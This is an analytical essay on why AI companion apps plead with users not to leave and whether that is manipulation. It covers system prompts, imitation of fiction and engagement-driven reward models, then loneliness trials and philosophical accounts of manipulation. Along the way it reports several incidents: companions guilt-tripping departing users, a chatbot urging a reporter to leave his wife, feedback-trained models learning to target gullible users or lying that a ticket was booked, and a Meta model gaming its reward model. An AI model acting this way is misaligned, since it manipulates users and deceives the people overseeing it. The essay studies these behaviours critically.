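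Appeals are easiest to trace when they are fixed text. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people who were deleting their accounts. The message listed "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together" among the things they would lose. This text was part of the app's interface rather than a character's reply, so someone at the company presumably wrote or approved it.

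Instructions to the model are harder to see. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, usually combining persona instructions with general rules. It could explicitly tell the model to give users a reason to stay when they say goodbye. It could also produce appeals indirectly, since a model told to be affectionate, stay in character and end every message with a question will probably answer many goodbyes with a question.

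At least the timing of re-engagement messages always depends on a company's decision, because the developer has to build the system that sends them. The wording can still come from the model or the character's description. A farewell appeal is a reply to the user's message, so even its timing is not evidence of the company's intentions.

### Habits from dialogue and fiction

A language model learns to continue text, and characters in romances and dramas often protest when someone says "I have to go." Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest that companions may be jealous and needy partly because of the jealousy in online writing and dramatic fiction. They also list engagement targets, commercial pressure and the wish to make characters believable as possible causes, and present all of these as hypotheses for others to test.

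A well-known example is a 2023 conversation between the reporter Kevin Roose and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When Roose said he was happily married, the chatbot told him he was not, "because you're not with me". Microsoft had little reason to instruct a search assistant to break up a marriage, so imitation is a more plausible source than instructions, although the conversation alone cannot confirm it.

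A controlled comparison gives better evidence that the underlying model matters. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ten language models through the same 1,300 combinations of user, companion character and situation. The models saw only the character's description, the conversation so far and a fixed cue to respond. They had no company instructions about retention. Another model played the user and pushed the companion towards one of 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation and control.

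Simulated users tried to provoke the companion into harmful behaviour, ranging from hate speech to infidelity. It gave in least often when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (3.8% of conversations) and most often on Qwen3-32B (43.2%). With OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini, it gave in 36.5% of the time. A developer's choice of model can therefore change the rate of harmful behaviour about elevenfold while the characters stay the same, but these figures don't measure how often companions make farewell appeals.

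The farewell experiment with the chatbot Jessie provides a smaller clue. De Freitas and colleagues scripted only Jessie's first reply to the goodbye, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In one conversation, GPT-4 later wrote "I fear being left alone again". Models tend to keep the tone of the text they continue, so one clingy line may lead to more without further instruction. Jessie's imitation of popular companion apps may also have contributed.

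Developers can choose what a model imitates. When Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai, built a chatbot in 2023, it found that training on ordinary conversations made the replies bland. It instead used a model trained on novels and other literature because the replies were more captivating. That model did not need instructions to write dramatically.

### Characters that other users wrote

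On a character marketplace, another user may have written the instructions that make a character clingy. Knox and colleagues note that Character.AI offers a character called "possessive boyfriend". Someone who opens a chat with it has reason to expect it to object to a goodbye.

Other users have no such warning. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's study whose companion threatened suicide had picked a user-written character without knowing the book it was based on. The character in the book had a mental illness, but the companion seemed like a gentleman at first. The companion's possessiveness may have come from the character's description, from what the model had learned about the book, or from both.

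Better models could give these descriptions more influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind its user-made characters. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% in conversations where testers mildly challenged the character. A model that follows descriptions this closely will play both relaxed and jealous friends more faithfully.

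User-written characters cannot explain every appeal. Replika has no catalogue of characters written by other users, but it also used manipulative tactics in the audit. On the marketplaces, the company still decides which characters to show first.

### From a user's reaction to a different reply

Training can make appeals more common without anyone asking for them. An early and unusually complete account of how this could happen comes from Chai. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a process with four steps:

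1. The app records what users do after each of the chatbot's replies.
2. A program turns these reactions into labels. For example, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least a set number of further messages, or if the user does not press the button that generates a new reply.
3. The developers train a reward model, a second and smaller model, to predict the label from the reply and the recent conversation.
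4. The chatbot then drafts four replies to each message, and the app shows the user the one that the reward model scores highest.

If r is a draft reply, its score is

R(r) = P(the reply counts as engaging | r and the conversation so far)

and the app displays the draft with the largest R. The chatbot itself does not change. The labels also cost almost nothing, because users create them by chatting. Chai's data contained 50 million partial conversations, and each tenfold increase in the number of training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

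These steps can favour farewell appeals even though none of them is specific to goodbyes. Suppose a chatbot answers 10% of goodbyes with a curiosity hook, and the reward model always scores hooks highest because they get replies. With four drafts, the chance that at least one is a hook is 1 − 0.9⁴, so users would see a hook after 34% of goodbyes instead of 10%. With 16 drafts, which Chai also tried, the figure would be 81%. If a company retrained its chatbot on the chosen replies, hooks would become more common among the drafts too, and the next round of selection would start from a higher rate.

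The definition of "engaging" affects which appeals are rewarded. If one further message from the user is enough, an appeal succeeds even when the user replies "I said I'm leaving", and repeating a goodbye counts much the same as changing one's mind. Chai required two further messages for its later reward models. Judging by the Jessie experiment, such a rule would mostly reward curiosity hooks, because the more plaintive appeals drew only about one message.

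### What Chai's experiment found

Irvine and colleagues tested the system on new users, whom they divided into a group with no reward model and three groups with differently trained ones. They then counted how many people were still using the app after 30 days. The figures are changes relative to the group without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
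|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

This is direct evidence that a company can raise retention by rewarding replies according to how users react. It also suggests that retention training doesn't always have to produce clingy companions. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, while one that favored avoiding replies people disliked raised it about twice as much. The margins of error are around 4.5 points, so the two best results are too close to separate. If users find a plea to stay irritating and press the button for another reply, the second kind of reward model will learn to avoid pleas.

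The percentages are relative, and the paper does not report the underlying retention rate. If 10% of users would otherwise have remained after a month, a 30.3% improvement would raise that to 13%. The abstract links the retention gain to an increase of up to 70% in conversation length, but the model with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. Some figures in the text are still placeholders, such as "X%".

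More importantly, Irvine and colleagues did not analyse how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones. Users may have stayed because the characters became funnier, more coherent, more explicit or more demanding.

### Engagement as a target at Meta

Nie and colleagues describe a more recent version of this process at Meta. They write that the company's character models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Their paper covers 15 versions of the model, which the team began developing in January 2024.

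Meta's main reward comes from a model trained to predict which of two character replies paid annotators will choose as more engaging. The developers also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They found these signals noisy, so they used them only to help select training examples. Much as at Chai, a reward model picks the best of several drafts, but Meta then trains the chatbot itself on the chosen drafts.

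The developers tested each version on randomly chosen users for a week. They measured "breadth" (how regularly people engaged) and "depth" (how much people engaged if they engaged at all). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous one, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

A rise in engagement is weak evidence that a companion has become more manipulative, because engagement can rise without more pressure on users. Meta increased engagement breadth by 1.7% by letting characters draw pictures on request. Its model also refused harmless requests less often. At Chai, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

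The twelfth version shows how this kind of training can go wrong. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. But depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The model had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model instead of replies that pleased users, and one symptom was a sharp increase in emojis. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

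A companion could acquire clingy habits in the same way, even if those habits did nothing for retention. Nie and colleagues tracked emojis, preachy tone, repeated phrases and several other features of the replies, but list no measure of guilt, pleading or resistance to goodbyes. A team that does not measure such habits may ship them without noticing. Testing can also spread pleading if the company keeps a version because it scores better, and that version happens to plead more.

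Chai and Meta mostly reward their models for what happens in the next few minutes. Chai checked retention after a month but trained on immediate reactions, and Meta's tests lasted a week. Neither company describes a reward based on whether users were later glad they had spent the time.

*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) presents a method for training a chatbot to prefer replies that lead to better reactions later in the conversation. The chatbot talks to a simulated user, and the method explores different ways the conversation could develop. Depending on which reaction earns the reward, this training could discourage an appeal that gets an answer but leaves the person annoyed, or it could teach a chatbot to build up to an appeal over several messages. The experiments covered emotional support and persuasion for good causes, not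 companions.

### Side effects that nobody asked for

Training can produce social behaviour that a developer did not want. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users. Knox and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". They also cite the company's later review as acknowledging that optimising for engagement can worsen sycophancy.

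The episode shows that a large developer can release a model that behaves in ways the developer did not choose. It is weaker evidence about farewell appeals, because a chatbot that merely agreed with everything would let users leave as soon as they said goodbye.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced behavior closer to manipulation in the laboratory. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some were gullible and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to do it.

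The chatbot learned to encourage the gullible users and give everyone else sensible advice, even when only 2% of users were gullible. The researchers at first stated this trait in the user's background information, but the chatbot also learned to target gullible users when other details distinguished them.

The usual remedies helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to change the therapist chatbot's behaviour, although it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. In another setting, a chatbot lied to users that it had booked a ticket when the booking system had failed. After the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip.

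The worry with companions is that a model might plead only with the people who tend to give in, and an audit might miss this. The simulated user in the six-app audit made casual, friendly conversation, so a companion that had learned to target lonely people would probably not have pleaded with it.

Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of one or two exchanges with simulated users, and rewarded approval instead of continued use. When they tried training over up to ten exchanges, it became unstable and did not produce more harm. The results show that user feedback can teach targeted manipulation, but not that any companion app has learned it.

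### What behaviour can reveal about its cause

The appeals in the audit came after only four exchanges, so De Freitas and colleagues reasonably concluded that they were part of the apps' default behaviour. That default could come from the system prompt, the model or the character's description, since all three are present from the first message.

Four exchanges may also be too few to show everything a companion does. Liao and colleagues found that longer conversations were more likely to turn harmful. The average rate rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. In 44% of the seven-exchange conversations that became harmful, the first harmful reply came after the third exchange.

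Flourish was the only app in the audit that made no appeals, but that does not prove that the other companies asked for them. Flourish may use a different model, a stricter prompt or a filter, and it has no catalogue of user-written characters. Its developer may also have prevented a behaviour that competitors never requested but did not remove.

Chai is some evidence against the view that engagement training alone explains these appeals. Its researchers had openly rewarded replies that kept people talking, yet Chai had the lowest rate of appeals among the five apps that made them. However, the audit came two years after the experiment, and the company may have changed its system in between.

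Chen and Hiniker's claim that companions "are designed to hold onto their users" goes further than their evidence, because they had no access to prompts or training records. Their participants reported similar behaviour from dedicated companion apps and general assistants. One woman, who used Claude and Gemini, asked her AI about a line thanking "my human partner" that it had added to an essay, and it replied by asking whether she would be willing. If products with such different business models behave alike, a shared cause such as similar training text becomes more likely, though several companies could also have made the same design choice.

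### Comparisons and records that could identify the source

Someone with access to a companion's components could change one at a time and see whether the appeals continue. Company records could then confirm the result:

| Possible source | What to change | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' instructions | The system prompt | Past versions of the prompt and notification rules, with the reasons for each edit |
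| Training for engagement | The model version, before and after that training | The labels, the reward model's scores for replies to goodbyes, and test results |
| Imitation | The text used for training | Appeals that were already present before any engagement training |
| User-written characters | The character's description | Who wrote it and what it says about parting |

Suppose an app makes an appeal after 60 of 200 goodbyes, but after only 20 when it has a plain system prompt and the same model and character. The original prompt then accounts for about 40 of the 60 appeals. If a different character reduces the remaining 20 to 5, most of those 20 came from the character description. The effects may not simply add up, because an instruction to be affectionate might produce pleading in one model and a kind goodnight in another. The tester would also have to try different combinations of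 prompt, model and character.

Outsiders can write their own characters on a marketplace, including a calm one whose description doesn't mention parting, and compare how the characters respond. But they usually cannot remove the company's prompt or obtain an earlier version of the model.

An internal document instructing the model to delay departing users would be nearly conclusive evidence that the appeals came from instructions. Such documents rarely become public except through leaks and lawsuits. A prompt with no such instruction would prove much less, since training could also have produced the appeals. The most informative training record would be the scores that the reward model gave to different answers to the same goodbye. If "Please don't leave" regularly scored higher than "Sleep well", training was pushing the model toward such appeals, even if nobody had noticed.

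A companion's own explanation of its appeals can't replace evidence about its instructions and training. When Williams and colleagues had their retrained models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading what the user had said.

Outsiders could run the test on training for one early system without Chai's help, because the company released models, code and anonymised conversations from its 2023 experiment. A researcher could take a reward model trained on that data, give it a few hundred goodbyes, each with a warm farewell and a plea to stay as possible replies, and count how often the plea scores higher. The result would apply only to an old system, but it would directly measure whether rewarding engagement favoured these appeals.

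## Does the extra use harm people or help them?

An appeal that brings someone back to a companion could help them if the conversation that follows leaves them better off. It is easy to confuse the effect of an appeal with the broader effects of having a companion or using one heavily. Trials that give a chatbot to some people and not to others can show whether companions help, while the evidence on whether heavy use is harmful comes mostly from surveys. To learn how appeals affect wellbeing, researchers would have to assign them to users at random and then follow those users.

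### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which used an earlier version of Jessie, the chatbot from the farewell experiments. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with Jessie, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among the 54 who talked to Jessie knowing it was a chatbot, and by 7.1 among the 46 who talked to a person. It rose by 4.9 among the 58 who did nothing.

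Loneliness fell by 3.1 points in the YouTube group, a change that was not statistically significant. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that a companion works better than watching videos, but the YouTube group had only 37 people, and a 3.7-point gap between groups this small could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the 314 people who completed a week with Jessie talked to it for 15 minutes a day, and their loneliness was on average 5.9 points lower after a session than before it. The 362 people in the comparison group only reported how lonely they felt each day. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, so talking to Jessie reduced loneliness after each session, but the benefit did not build up. The version in the Journal of Consumer Research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions".

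A third experiment, with 1,381 people, suggests that the companion's manner matters. Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in one session, compared with 2.1 for an assistant that ran on the same model but showed no emotion. Users of a third chatbot, which could only do things like arithmetic and grammar, answered the same questions twice and reported no relief, so the improvement with Jessie was probably not just people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Jessie's users also felt more "heard" (71 out of 100, compared with 25 for the assistant's users).

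### Trials that lasted longer

Trials of two weeks or more have been less encouraging. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes one in which first-semester university students either texted a supportive chatbot, texted another first-year student or wrote a short journal entry each day. According to PsyPost, students felt better right after texting the chatbot, but by the end they were as lonely as those who kept a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely.

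In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion every day for three weeks did no better or worse socially than people who played word games. But those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends.

A four-week study of ChatGPT use by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI also found no clear differences between the groups it compared. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. An early version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported some differences in loneliness and dependence between these groups. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant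 effects of the assigned conditions. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

The largest trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with people who carried on as usual, this group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. They still found the conversations pleasant, according to Fortune (2026).

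| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness or social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 1 week | No chatbot | Less lonely after each session |
| Students, in beSpacific | 296 | 2 weeks | Human peer or journal | No gain from the chatbot |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No overall effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant differences |
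| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | No significant differences |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Usual habits | Lonelier, more dinners alone |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, while Fréget and colleagues measured it after a month. A conversation can cheer someone up for an hour and still replace time they would have spent with a friend.

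The Kirk trial gives some support to this idea. People who discussed emotional matters with the AI for a month ended with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that could have been better spent, rather than doing direct damage. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood during a session by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

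The French result is the most worrying, but it is limited evidence about companions. The participants chose their own tools, which may not have been companion apps, and they had personal conversations because researchers asked them to. Someone who seeks out a companion may get more from it. The study also had more than 12,000 participants, enough to detect even a small average effect.

### Why heavy users tend to be lonelier

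In the ChatGPT trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores at the start. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, an article on a separate study, reports a correlation of −0.47 between wellbeing and using chatbots mainly for companionship.

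Neither result shows whether heavy use or loneliness came first. Heavy use could make people lonely by taking time from friends, or loneliness could make people use a companion more. Something else could also cause both, such as moving to a new city, which can leave a person with no friends nearby and more free time. If loneliness drives use, taking the companion away would leave the person just as lonely and with nobody to talk to.

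*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used social chatbots more, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Both could be true, and an isolated person could end up in a cycle of more chatbot use and more isolation. But PsyPost notes that the study was observational and relied on people's own reports, so it cannot settle the cause.

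The ChatGPT trial also provides a more direct test, because the version of the chatbot people were assigned affected how long they used it. Those given the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 42% more than the 4.4 minutes for those who typed. Yet the revised analysis found no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. This suggests that much of the correlation with heavy use reflects the kind of people who become heavy users. It is far from proof, since the increase was less than two minutes a day and a voice changes more than how long people use a chatbot.

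The direction of cause is also unclear in research on romantic relationships. A survey of young adults published by the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Nearly 69% of respondents said it was important that their partner never learn the full extent of this, according to AfroTech. The lead author, Brian Willoughby, said it was unclear whether people in poor relationships turn to AI or AI partners make people less committed.

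Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed had become less interested in human partners. They said their AI relationships had raised their expectations and given them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. Staying single for that reason could leave them worse or better off, depending on whom they would otherwise have dated.

### Three kinds of compulsive use

For some people, the problem is that they want to stop and can't. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described themselves as addicted to AI chatbots. They distinguished three types:

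- Escapist roleplay (125 entries), in which people become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. Many said they had struggled with excessive daydreaming before.
- Pseudosocial companionship (86 entries), in which people become attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner. Loneliness was a common background.
- Epistemic rabbit holes (13 entries), in which people cannot stop asking questions.

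The remaining entries had too little information to assign a type. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32% described conflict with work, study or other activities, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and said that doing anything else made their chest hurt.

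Appeals to stay or return would probably matter most for people attached to a companion. Eleven entries complained of emotional manipulation through humanlike design, and one person said that Character.AI's account-deletion message would upset children and make them reconsider at the last moment. But the largest group described being drawn back by stories they had created themselves, and a rule against clingy goodbyes would do little for them.

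The methods that helped people stop also differed by type, although the numbers are tiny. Simply trying to break the habit, for example by deleting the app, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Hobbies and other creative outlets helped in 18 of 19 roleplay cases. Spending more time with real people helped in all four companionship cases and in none of the three roleplay cases.

These accounts show that some people experience serious distress, but they can't show how many, because the researchers searched Reddit for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and excluded posts by people who had not had the problem themselves. Critics also doubt that "AI chatbot addiction" is a useful diagnosis, because there is little evidence of lasting impairment. Shen and colleagues reply that some of the posts describe that kind of harm. Self-reports on a forum are weak evidence for a new disorder, but they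 justify studying these users directly.

### People whom an average can hide

Suppose 100 people use a companion for a month. If 95 of them feel one point better and five feel 15 points worse, the average improves by 0.2 points. Researchers who looked only at the average would report no harm, or even a small benefit, although five people had become much worse off.

The Kirk trial found extra cases of a dependency-like pattern but no average effect on health. That pattern is not itself an illness, but it suggests that the AI affected people differently. A trial of this size could not detect rarer harms. If one person in 1,000 had a severe reaction, about two participants would have been affected, too few to distinguish from chance.

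Reports of individual crises fill some of this gap. JCOTS cites a New York Times count of more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within about a year. These cases show that severe outcomes occur alongside chatbot use, but not how often the chatbot caused them.

In the ChatGPT trial, people who had already used companion apps tended to end the month more dependent on the chatbot, as did those who trusted it more. People who form strong attachments to others tended to end the month lonelier. Fang and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, but the patterns matter for companion apps because 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial's average results therefore mostly reflect people unlike those apps' regular users.

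JCOTS concludes that the scientific evidence on minors is limited, although their developmental needs may make them more vulnerable. The main trials recruited adults, with an average age of about 40 in both the ChatGPT trial and the week-long trial of Jessie, so they are little help here. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using it for emotional support or creative writing, and some became overly attached. The Gallup survey of young people found a link between AI friends and loneliness but, like the adult surveys, doesn't establish which leads to the other. Lawsuits allege far worse outcomes, including teenagers' deaths, but don't establish how common they are.

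Isolated users give up less time with other people when they talk to a companion, and may value the relief more, but they may also find it hardest to leave. One Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' study had moved away and gone years "without kind human interaction", and felt loved by a chatbot. They eventually deleted the app and contacted old friends, which they found more rewarding. Rose Guingrich, a psychologist quoted by Scientific American, asks what alternatives such people have and how accessible they are. The student trial suggests that even a stranger of the same age can be a better alternative than a chatbot, if someone arranges the introduction.

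### The missing study

A person can benefit from having a companion and still be worse off for a session that an appeal produced. Let W(s) be someone's wellbeing when they have s sessions a week. A trial that compares a companion with no companion estimates

W(s) − W(0)

whereas an appeal that leads to one more session changes wellbeing by

W(s + 1) − W(s)

An AI companion can help a user a great deal even when one more session would do harm. A chat after work might ease the user's loneliness, but another at one in the morning might make them lose sleep.

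The message itself can also affect people who don't respond to it. In the earlier example, 1,000 absent users receive "I miss you" and 200 return, 170 of whom would have returned anyway. Suppose that each of the 30 extra visits improves the user's wellbeing by 5 points, a total gain of 150. If reading the message lowers the 1,000 recipients' wellbeing by an average of 0.2 points, the total loss is 200, so the appeal does more harm than good even though every extra visit helped. If recipients enjoyed the message instead, the appeal would do more good than harm.

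The 30 people who return because of the appeal are also unlikely to be typical users. They may be lonelier, more attached or more prone to guilt, so the average effect of a session on other users is a poor guide to its effect on them.

Each existing experiment lacks part of what is needed to show whether the extra use harms or helps people. Fréget and colleagues measured people's wellbeing, but they increased use by asking people to chat, not through a companion's appeals. The farewell experiments used real appeals and recorded reactions such as anger, but they lasted a single session. In the week-long loneliness experiment, Jessie checked in with people who had been silent for two minutes, with lines such as "Are you still there?" Everyone who talked to Jessie had this feature, so the effect of these check-ins cannot be separated from that of the rest of the conversation.

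None of these studies randomly assigned retention appeals and then tracked users' wellbeing, and it appears that no other study has either. A companion company could do this on its own app by withholding the appeals from randomly chosen users and asking everyone some months later how they were sleeping, how lonely they felt and how often they saw their friends.

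## When is an appeal to stay manipulation, and how should it be classified?

In their study of farewells, De Freitas and colleagues call a message emotionally manipulative if it invokes a particular emotion, comes after the user has clearly signalled that they are leaving, and exploits an emotional vulnerability to override that intention. These criteria work well enough for an audit. But a friend who says "Oh, stay a bit longer" also appeals to a feeling after a goodbye, so the classification depends largely on what counts as exploiting a vulnerability.

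Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation. They include charm, guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail (such as threatening to sulk or to end a friendship), all of which a companion can use in a chat window.

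Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Their main proposals lead to different conclusions about a line the chatbot Jessie used in the farewell experiment: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

### Influence that the user does not notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting weaknesses in how they make decisions. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. A manipulator can plant a false belief, but can also tempt someone or make them feel guilty without their noticing.

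The definition fits some things a companion app could do. Susser and colleagues worried about companies inferring when people are vulnerable, and they cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A companion app has less need to infer such feelings, because its users state them outright. If an app detected that someone felt lonely on Sunday evenings and timed its messages to match without telling them, that would be a clear case of hidden influence.

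Jessie's plea is a harder case because it openly asks the user to stay. Guilt trips are a standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) also raise this counterexample in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, but they still consider covertness a good proxy for manipulation because more covertness generally means more manipulation.

Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide it and failed. Strictly speaking, they say, a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of the strategy. After the Jessie experiment, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, and several people described the chatbot's goodbye as "clingy" or "possessive". Oddly, if any of them had recognised the tactic immediately but stayed another minute out of politeness, the manipulation would count as a failure under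 this definition, even though it had kept that person in the chat.

Another defense of the view is that only the motive has to be hidden. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always present intentions other than their real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. A companion fits Belohrad's description better than the teenager does, because its message gives loneliness as the reason to stay, while the company may allow such messages because they bring in revenue. But some users, like the woman on Maoxiang, suspect the commercial motive and feel sorry for the companion anyway.

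### Trickery and pressure

A second view is that manipulation is a kind of trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, to manipulate people is to try to make them fall short of standards for belief, emotion and attention. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision.

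This account explains what is wrong with Jessie's plea even if the user sees through it. Someone who closes a chatbot has hurt nobody, so guilt about leaving doesn't suit the situation. The account also covers the curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), which shifts the user's attention from their reasons for leaving to an unfinished sentence.

The trickery account explains nagging and emotional blackmail less well. A user who sends one more message just to stop a companion asking may have no false belief and no misplaced emotion. A third group of philosophers therefore describes at least some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could say no, but agrees because refusing feels awkward. Many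 of the polite replies to Jessie look similar. But pressure describes the curiosity hook poorly, because the hook makes leaving only slightly more uncomfortable.

In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas, arguing that people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers most companion appeals but doesn't explain what the two methods have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure leads people to act against their better judgement. Someone who meant to go to bed at eleven but is still comforting a companion at one in the morning has plausibly made the second kind of mistake. It is less clear that someone who decides a kind word is worth 30 seconds has made any mistake.

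Others doubt that manipulation can be defined. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats it as a matter of degree, with several typical features, none of them essential. These include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, affecting the target in unwanted ways and departing from what people expect in the situation. Anne Barnhill argues that applied ethics can often do without an agreed definition, and should instead identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. This seems the most practical approach for AI companions, because a designer can change a feature of a message without first settling the definition.

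### Can a chatbot manipulate without intending to?

Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent, yet a companion's plea may come from training or imitation without anyone having asked for it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, deal with this problem directly. They describe possible definitions of AI manipulation in terms of four properties:

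- incentive, or whether influencing people increases the reward a system receives in training
- intent, or whether the system behaves as if it were planning how to achieve some objective
- covertness, or how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them
- harm, or whether the influence leaves them worse off

They identify incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. For a companion trained on engagement, the simplest version is:

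companion's reply → user keeps chatting → reward

The system's reply affects its reward through the user's behaviour, so the system has an incentive to influence that behaviour, though it may never learn to act on the incentive. A system can also manipulate people without such an incentive, for example by imitating manipulative dialogue in novels.

A system without a mind can have intent in the sense Carroll and colleagues use. They cite Henry Ashton's definition, which has four conditions: the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The reply-selection system that Chai tested in 2023 comes close to meeting these conditions because it picked whichever draft it predicted would keep the user chatting. In this thin sense, it arguably intended to keep people talking. A model that produced the same plea to stay because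 it was trained on a lot of romantic fiction would not meet the conditions.

Adaptation is another possible sign of intent. If users stopped responding to guilt and the companion switched to flattery after further training, that would be some evidence that the system was pursuing longer conversations and that guilt had only been a means to them.

Intending to keep someone talking is not the same as intending to manipulate them, but several philosophers think that even people can manipulate without intending to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the method. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives neglectful relatives extravagant gifts and, without consciously meaning to, makes them feel guilty. On Baron's view, a company that rewards replies for keeping people talking, and never checks the content of those replies, could be manipulating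 its users. It aims to keep them talking, and its failure to check is arguably reckless.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to identify an AI system's intention, including its designers' aims, the product's purpose and its foreseeable effects. Foreseeability is probably the easiest to apply to companions. The audit of farewells appeared in 2025, so the makers of the five apps that pleaded with users can hardly call such messages unforeseeable.

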